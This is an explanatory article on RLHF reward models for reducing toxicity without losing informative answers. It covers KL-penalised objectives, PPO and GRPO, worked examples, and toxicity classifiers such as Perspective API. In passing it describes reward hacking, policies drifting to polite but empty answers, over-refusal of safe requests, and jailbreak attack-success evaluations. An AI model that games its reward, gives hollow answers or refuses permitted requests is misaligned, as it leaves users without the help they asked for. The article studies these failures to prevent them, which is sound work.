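# Choosing a reward model for RLHF: reducing toxicity without losing informative answers

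## What a reward model does in RLHF, and what toxicity and informativeness mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. After its first training on web text, a language model continues a prompt in whatever way such text tends to continue, and RLHF changes which continuations are probable. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI brought the method to wide notice with InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow the training on web text, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,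 describes it as the stage that mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

At this stage, the language model learns about good and bad answers only through the reward model's score. If a developer who wants less abusive output scores answers on abuse alone, an answer with no content scores as high as a useful, non-abusive one.

### One training step

Training begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of adding more questions. They keep two copies of this model. Training changes one copy, called the policy, while the other, called the reference model, stays frozen as a record of the starting point.

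Suppose a prompt asks why a smoke alarm chirps once a minute. The policy generates one or more responses, and the reward model takes the prompt together with each response and outputs a single number. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. No person needs to look at the responses during this loop, because the reward model's scores replace labellers' judgements. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's team ran the loop on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

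In the standard set-up, the reward model gives the whole response a single score. If a reply has four useful sentences and one insult, the score doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

Any program that turns a prompt and a response into a number can serve as a reward model. A toxicity classifier estimates whether a text is abusive, hateful or insulting, and a developer can use it as a reward model by giving higher rewards for lower estimates. A preference reward model learns to score responses from human or AI choices between two responses. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade responses, often against written rules. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had such judges either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer alone.

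### The objective

A reward model is a stand-in for the quality its makers care about. Enough optimisation against it tends to produce responses that score high without having that quality, which researchers call reward hacking, and past some point a rising score no longer means better answers (over-optimisation). The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty included, training searches for the policy that maximises

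$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a response, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The objective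 has an exact solution, which shows how each response's probability depends on its score and its probability under the reference model.

If each token in a 100-token response is about 1.22 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, each log-ratio is about 0.2 and they sum to about 20. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the deduction is about one point of reward. That value of $\beta$ is the default in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. Whether one point is a lot depends on the reward model. It is the entire range of a classifier that outputs scores from 0 to 1, but the scores of two sample summaries in Hugging Face's training log differ by almost three points. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that its own runs tolerated very different output ranges. Those experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.05 as standard but got better results from 0.0325 with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models,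 which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to over-optimise against.

The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it deducts as much for a move towards fuller answers as for an equal move towards empty ones. InstructGPT's objective also had a third term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict its original training text, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on standard language tests.

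### Where the score enters in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, treats every token as a separate action. The KL deduction applies at each token, but the reward model's score usually arrives only at the last one, so PPO needs a way to assign credit to earlier tokens. It uses another network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Developers often start the value model from a copy of the reward model. Each token's advantage comes from the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward the value model predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits the size of each update. At Hugging Face's default setting, the training objective does not improve further once a token's probability has moved more than 20% beyond what it was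 when the policy generated the response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, the result is the advantage for every token in that response. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, with $\beta$ set to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Some later work omits the penalty, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) for mathematics, where the reward comes from a rule-based check of the answer.

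That division matters when a toxicity classifier supplies the reward. Suppose four polite responses to the smoke-alarm question earn civility scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. The first gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the last about −1.4, the same as if the scores had been 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Noise in the classifier's scores for polite answers can therefore affect the policy about as strongly as a real difference in abuse.

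### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark out of ten that means the same thing every day. Preference reward models therefore learn from pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, supplies the link between choices and scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

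$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, this means minimising

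$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model already scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores only slightly. If it scores the chosen response two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the scores change much more.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's team shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. The comparisons came from labellers ranking sets of four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

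Such a score can predict labellers' choices only up to a point. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model used in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) predicted 69% of choices correctly on pairs outside its training data. The pairs also don't record why a labeller preferred one answer. It may have been more accurate or just friendlier, and the loss is the same in both cases.

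### Three properties that come apart

Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive wording. Harmfulness is how much a response helps someone cause harm, however polite its wording. Informativeness is how much correct information a response gives that is relevant to the user's request.

Replies about smoke alarms can show how toxicity, informativeness and harmfulness differ. One reply to the question about chirping might be "It's the battery, genius. Put in a new one, hold the test button, and stop ignoring it for weeks." This is mildly toxic, quite informative and harmless. Another might be "Thank you for your question! Smoke alarms are an important part of home safety, and a chirping sound can have a number of causes. It is always a good idea to look into it and to contact a qualified professional if you are concerned." This is polite, but it doesn't tell the user to change the battery. If a different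 user asks how to silence every alarm in a block of flats so that the tenants will sleep through a fire, and the policy replies "Happy to help!" and gives working instructions, the response is harmful and, for its purpose, informative. A toxicity classifier may well give it the same near-perfect score as the second reply.

A user can have a legitimate need for toxic text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the example of someone who wants abusive text to train a better toxicity detector. Harm also depends on how an output is used, and OpenAI's team stopped asking labellers whether an output was potentially harmful because the question required too much speculation about what people would do with it. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected class.

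A policy can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing requests. Refusing a request that it could have answered safely is called over-refusal. For example, a policy might refuse to explain how to switch off a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast because the request mentions disabling a safety device.

### How researchers measure them

For toxicity the standard test is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half, had language models continue the first halves, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. This is a commercial classifier whose makers count a comment as toxic if its rudeness or unreasonableness would tend to drive people out of a discussion. Each prompt gets several continuations, and there are different ways to reduce their scores to one figure. Write $t(c_{p,i})$ for the classifier's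 score on the $i$-th of $K$ continuations of prompt $p$, and $|P|$ for the number of prompts. Then

$$\text{mean toxicity}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}t(c_{p,i}),\qquad \text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}\max_{i}\,t(c_{p,i})$$

If four continuations of one prompt have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean of 0.3 describes ordinary behaviour and the maximum of 0.9 describes the worst case. Gehman and colleagues also counted how often at least one continuation reached 0.5. For GPT-3, this happened on half of the non-toxic prompts.

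Maximum toxicity scores from different papers are seldom comparable, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) sampled ten, and Li and colleagues sampled five. The classifier is also less reliable on model output, the text that matters here, than on web documents. When the RealToxicityPrompts team checked two samples of 100 by hand, they agreed with the classifier 88% of the time on web documents but 80% on GPT-2's output. Such classifiers also overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English. A model can also get a perfect score by saying nothing. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, assigned empty continuations a toxicity of 0.0 and compared them to a chatbot refusing to respond.

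In harmfulness tests such as *HarmBench* (2024), by contrast, testers try to elicit harmful behaviours from a model. HarmBench lists 510 of these behaviours and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an evaluator finds that the model complied. This rate depends heavily on the evaluator. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same outputs, produced by attaching machine-optimised strings to 520 harmful requests. For one model, Llama-3, HarmBench's own classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%. The researchers' own labels gave 5.0%, though these came from a single annotator.

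Much of that gap comes from apparent refusals that OpenAI's tool flagged as harmful. The tool scores the response without the request, and of the 34 Llama-3 responses that it flagged as harmful but human labelers did not, 32 looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Used as a reward model, such a tool would penalize the policy for mentioning a weapon while declining to help with it. HarmBench's classifier made the opposite error and missed 14 successful requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Evaluators also differ over whether compliance is enough or the output must be capable of doing damage. Wan and colleagues counted compliant instructions for weapons or hacking even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly mislead someone.

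A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. Of 76 papers on attacks against language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported attack success and only three evaluated utility. XSTest and OR-Bench partly address this by measuring how often a model refuses prompts that look dangerous but are safe to answer. They detect open refusals better than evasions. An evaluator that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count the empty reply about smoke alarms as an answer, and a low refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers were good.

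Win rate gets closer to that question. AlpacaEval gives a model a fixed set of instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins, so it depends on the baseline. OpenAI's labellers, comparing answers by hand, preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Win rate also reflects style as well as content. Lambert cites AlpacaEval 2 as a gauge of "chattiness", and a judge may pick a fluent, well-formatted answer even if it contains no more information.

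Measuring informativeness requires checking the content of answers directly. A factual check tests whether the claims in an answer are true, and a completeness check counts how many of the points a good answer should cover appear in it. Both are needed because an empty reply makes no false claims and a long list of fabrications may touch every point. Multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge take less effort. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to give false answers, and found that accuracy fell by 25% on average after RLHF on general preference data, while toxicity hardly changed. Their models had at most seven billion parameters, and picking an option from a list is a different task from writing an answer. Human checkers have limits too. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can tell whether code would run may accept a fabricated claim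 about an unfamiliar country.

Length is a poor measure of informativeness, although it is the simplest one and longer answers have room for more content. Length bias is a familiar side effect of RLHF, and a policy rewarded for long answers can write more without adding information. In the smoke alarm example, the uninformative reply is more than twice as long as the rude one that mentions the battery.

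## How the reward score decides which answers become more likely

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy for each prompt takes the reference model's probability for every response, multiplies it by an exponential of the response's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

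*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model supplies the prior probabilities and the exponential of the score supplies the evidence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula to train policies on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

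### Deriving the formula

The derivation takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out in much this form. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

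By the definition of $\pi^*$, the denominator is $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Taking $Z$ out of the logarithm leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

### An invented example: three summaries of an angry chat

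Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise support chats, including one in which a customer was rude to an agent. Assume the reference model can produce only three summaries of this chat, which keeps the arithmetic short. The example and its numbers are fictional.

- A is accurate but repeats an insult: "We charged the customer twice for a router. He wants the money back by Friday and says our agent is a useless moron."
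- B is accurate and civil: "We charged the customer twice for a router. He is furious and wants the money back by Friday."
- C is civil and says almost nothing: "The customer contacted us about a recent order."

One possible reward is a civility score from a toxicity classifier, with higher values for less toxic text. It gives A 0 points, B 2 and C 3. B scores below C because a classifier may treat a word like "furious" as slightly hostile. Another possible reward is a preference score from a reward model trained on agents' choices between summaries. It gives A 1 point, B 3 and C 0.

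| Summary | Reference probability | Civility score | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Preference score | Optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, insulting | 50% | 0 | 7% | 0.5% | 1 | 18% |
| B: accurate, civil | 30% | 2 | 33% | 17% | 3 | 79% |
| C: civil, almost empty | 20% | 3 | 60% | 83% | 0 | 3% |

For the civility score with β at 1, the weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50 for A, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for B and 0.2 × e³ = 4.02 for C. They add up to 6.73, and C's share of that is 60%.

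The civility score cuts the probability of an insulting summary from 50% to 7%, but it also cuts the probability of a summary that mentions the double charge from 80% to 40%. With the preference score, 97% of summaries mention the double charge, but 18% contain the insult. A developer who checked only toxicity would choose the civility score.

The optimum is a mixture because always writing the same summary incurs a large penalty. A policy that always wrote C would score 3 points with a penalty of about 1.6, which leaves 1.4. The mixture in the table scores 2.4 points on average with a penalty of about 0.5, which leaves 1.9. At this optimum, each summary's score minus β times its log-ratio is 1.9, so shifting probability from one summary to another would gain nothing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from this condition.

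### Score differences and the size of β

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)/\beta}$$

The reward model affects the relative probability of two summaries only through the difference between their scores. If the classifier gave every summary of this chat ten extra points, the optimal policy would not change. Rafailov and colleagues show that this also holds when the number of added points differs from prompt to prompt. So if a reward model gives low scores to everything written about angry customers, that alone doesn't make it favour one kind of summary over another.

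The scale of the scores matters only in combination with β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. When β falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the probability of the almost empty summary rises from 60% to 83% under the civility score. Under the preference score, the probability of the accurate, civil summary rises from 79% to 97%, and that of the insulting one falls to 3%. Stronger optimisation therefore helps or hurts depending on which response scores highest.

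The ratio also shows how much higher an answer must score to make up for a low probability under the reference model. If an empty answer is a thousand times less probable than a full one under the reference model, the two become equally probable at the optimum when the empty answer scores higher by β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. For a classifier with outputs from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.05, that difference is about 0.35.

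The optimum approaches the reference model as β grows, and puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, as β approaches zero. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation would cause this collapse even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best response lowers the expected reward. They list translation, summarisation and dialogue among the tasks where researchers have seen this make text less fluent or more repetitive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the KL penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty.

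According to the formula, responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, however small β is. A policy that cannot represent the exact optimum may still lose variety among those responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a pass-or-fail reward to train very simple policies that choose each token based only on the previous one. With β at 0.02, an average of 99.6% of outputs passed, but entropy, a measure of variety, fell to 0.23, close to the value of zero for a model that always gives the same output.

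### What happens to qualities that the score leaves out

The same formula predicts how any other property of the responses will change. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the property, for example 1 if a summary mentions the double charge and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

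Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. A property becomes more common if, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, it has a positive covariance with the exponential of the score, and less common if that covariance is negative. When β is large, the change in its frequency is approximately its covariance with the score itself, divided by β. In the example, mentioning the double charge has a covariance of −0.36 with the civility score and +0.28 with the preference score.

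Training can reduce content even when the classifier doesn't penalise it. Suppose a better classifier ignores the word "furious" and gives both B and C 3 points. B and C then keep their ratio of three to two, but with β at 1, the share of summaries that mention the double charge still falls from 80% to 62%. Much of that 80% came from A, the insulting summary, and when A loses probability, some of it goes to C, which doesn't mention the charge. The reward does nothing to prevent this loss, and the KL penalty doesn't favour B over C.

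The covariance with the score itself can predict the wrong direction of change when β is small. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the sign. Something similar happens to B with the original civility scores. Its covariance with the score is positive (+0.24), and as β falls from a high value, B's probability at the optimum rises from 30% to a peak of about 37%, near a β of 1.9. It then drops to 33% at a β of 1 and 17% at 0.5. B gains only while its score of 2 is above the policy's average, and the average eventually passes 2 as C becomes more likely. A developer who tried only weak optimisation (high β) would see accurate, civil summaries becoming more common and might wrongly expect the trend to continue.

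### How closely training follows the formula

No algorithm can calculate $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Training instead samples some responses and adjusts the policy a little at a time. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses gain probability along the way. In their simplest case, with no KL penalty, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, from which the policy computes its probability. The logit changes at the rate

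$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Under the civility score the average starts at 1.2, so the rates are −0.60 for A, +0.24 for B and +0.36 for C.

Because the rate includes the response's own probability, a scoring error on a response the policy almost never gives has little effect. Errors on responses that score below average are usually harmless too, unless the response was the best available. The civility score's error on C is harmful because C already has a probability of 20% and scores well above average despite being nearly useless.

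Shang and colleagues also prove that a mediocre response can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy gives it more often than the best response. Scoring the mediocre response lower than it deserves can therefore speed up improvement. An accurate but rude summary could be such a response. Penalizing its rudeness too heavily would then help the policy reach B sooner, provided that B also outscores C. The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network, though the team also ran experiments with real language models.

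Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule directly in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They made eight altered copies of a reward model, each with higher or lower scores for features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries. They trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each copy for 200 steps and compared the results with training against an unaltered control. Before any of these 54 runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score.

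For six of the altered reward models, 20 of the 24 forecasts gave the same direction of change for every starting policy, and all 20 were correct. The covariances also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length. The analysis left out the other two altered reward models, under which 48% and 30% of responses reached the length limit.

The team compared this forecast with a more obvious one, which deletes a feature from a response and measures how much the score drops. That method explained only 50% of the changes, mainly because it failed on length, where it explained 7% and the covariance explained 84%. The team's explanation is that responses with headers tend to be longer, so raising the reward for headers also favors longer responses, an effect that is missed when each feature is scored separately. Penalizing insults could remove informative content in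 the same way, but the experiment measured only formatting and length, not toxicity or informativeness.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training reaches the optimum. They raised the reward for formatting and trained for 400 steps with β at 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. At all three settings, the policies changed at about the same speed at first and then levelled off. If training had reached the optimum, the change at 0.0025 should have been about four times the change at 0.01, but it was only 1.9 times as large. The formula's percentages are therefore better read as the optimum that training moves toward, which a particular run may not reach.

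### Why an accurate score can train a policy slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. But the formula and the training updates also depend on the size of the score differences, which accuracy doesn't measure. If the preference model in the example gave A, B and C 0.01, 0.03 and 0 points, it would still rank every pair correctly, but with β at 1 the optimum would be 49.8%, 30.5% and 19.7%, almost the same as the reference model.

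Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate the speed of training to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the responses that a policy gives to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so common responses count for more than rare ones. A toxicity classifier may score slurs and ordinary sentences almost its full range apart and still have a tiny reward variance for a policy that never writes slurs.

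Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the training score and the true quality that score represents. Low variance slows training because, when all the probable responses earn nearly the same score, none has much advantage over the others, so the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is close to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly, because its rate of change is small too.

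Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise true quality, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. This doesn't make accuracy a disadvantage, because at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy efficiently and others don't.

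Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model ArmoRM stood in for true human preferences, so they could measure real improvement exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate by definition. They put all scores on a common scale because multiplying the rewards by a constant would otherwise have raised the variance.

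The five trained models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The compressed model was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11, and it raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained models did better than ArmoRM's own uncompressed scores, which had a variance of 0.26.

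After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule. The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

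High variance speeds up training but doesn't ensure that the answers improve. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed between policies. Malik and colleagues likewise found that a reward model built on a different model family from the policy can give much worse results after RLHF, even if its benchmark score is high.

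Developers can also use reward variance to identify which prompts are contributing to training. *MMR1* (2025), on models that reason about images and text, proves for a basic training algorithm that the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance. With a toxicity classifier, prompts like the angry chat, where the policy gives both insulting and civil answers, would contribute most, while a request for a recipe would contribute little.

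GRPO's division by the spread of the scores keeps updates large even when the scores barely vary, but it also amplifies noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generators. Common reward models give almost identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and the score can keep rising while the images get worse. The division also weakens the KL penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the penalty has less weight relative to the reward as the policy concentrates on a single response, so GRPO doesn't settle exactly on $\pi^*$. If a policy has learned to give nearly the same polite, empty answer every time, the penalty that should pull it back towards the reference model's fuller answers may be at its weakest.

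## Toxicity classifiers as reward models

A toxicity classifier is among the easiest reward models to obtain. Developers can download one, run it on the policy's responses and use its output as the score, without collecting human comparisons of answers. The behaviour it rewards depends on the labels it was trained on and how much of the exchange it receives as input.

### From labelled comments to a score

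Developers usually build a toxicity classifier from a pretrained encoder, a language model that turns text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. They add a final layer with one output per label, then train the model on comments that people have labelled. A widely used dataset from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, contains 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, each labelled with the fraction of raters who called it toxic.

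Developers have to turn those fractions into labels. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. This rule gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments, and excluded almost 400,000 that a minority of raters had called toxic. Their classifier therefore had no labelled examples of the mild rudeness that people disagree about.

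For each text, the final layer produces one logit per label, a number with no fixed upper or lower limit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, neutral and toxic, the probability of "neutral" depends only on the gap between the two logits, through the same function σ that the Bradley–Terry model applies to score differences:

$$p_{\text{neutral}}=\sigma\big(z_{\text{neutral}}-z_{\text{toxic}}\big)$$

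The classifier usually receives the response without the prompt, so a polite sentence gets the same reward whether it answers this prompt or a different one. Any tendency to answer the question then has to come from the reference model. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the response is true, so "We charged the customer twice" and "We charged the customer nine times" would get almost the same score.

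### Meta's hate-speech model

Two well-known teaching examples of using RLHF to reduce toxicity use the same classifier, a hate-speech model from Meta (then Facebook). It builds on RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) first trained a version on 11 public datasets of hateful and toxic text, containing 468,928 entries. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators then wrote text to fool the current version, and the researchers trained each new version on entries from earlier rounds. From the second round on, half of the new entries were existing entries with small edits that reversed the correct label.

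The annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test suite, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. The public version is called *LFTW R4 Target*. By the paper's naming convention, this is the model that annotators tried to fool in round four, so it was trained on data from the first three rounds.

The labels cover only hate, which is narrower than toxicity. Vidgen and colleagues define hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation, and they exclude abuse of some groups, including men and white people. Annotators sometimes made a hateful entry non-hateful by replacing "black people" with "the local council". Even if the classifier had learned this definition perfectly, a policy could insult the council or a customer and still earn the full reward.

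In practice, the classifier also gives high scores to some ordinary insults, perhaps because the 11 older datasets included general toxicity. Hugging Face's documentation for its toxicity metric, which uses this classifier by default, lists scores of 0.86 for "he is a douchebag" and 0.0002 for "she went to the library". A developer who wants to discourage rudeness in general can't tell from the definition which insults the model will catch, and would have to test it on examples.

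### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective API covers rudeness more broadly. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw has offered it for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

That score is hard to interpret because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, it doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many people would object to it. Jigsaw also normalised it on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real streams of text. The published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it was either.

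A more basic problem for long answers is that the API scores only the first 501 characters. A policy trained against it would not be penalized for an insult in the fourth paragraph.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. A developer who compared scores from before and after such an update could mistake a change in the API for an improvement from training.

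Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and February 2026 as the deadline for new usage requests. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and names no successor, mentioning only "various tools" that Perspective inspired.

Hartmann and colleagues examined several substitutes and found none that both defines what it measures and lets users cite a fixed version. Detoxify is the most used open alternative, but it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity because its maker, Unitary, trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions (Unitary, *unbiased toxic roberta*). It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it. Guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, can take a written policy as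 part of their input, so developers can supply their own definition but must also track versions of that text.

A classifier with downloadable weights has an advantage for training because its scores can't change halfway through a run. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to calibrate a new classifier to the Perspective scale for comparison with older results, but not to score a new policy's responses.

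### Hugging Face's detoxification example

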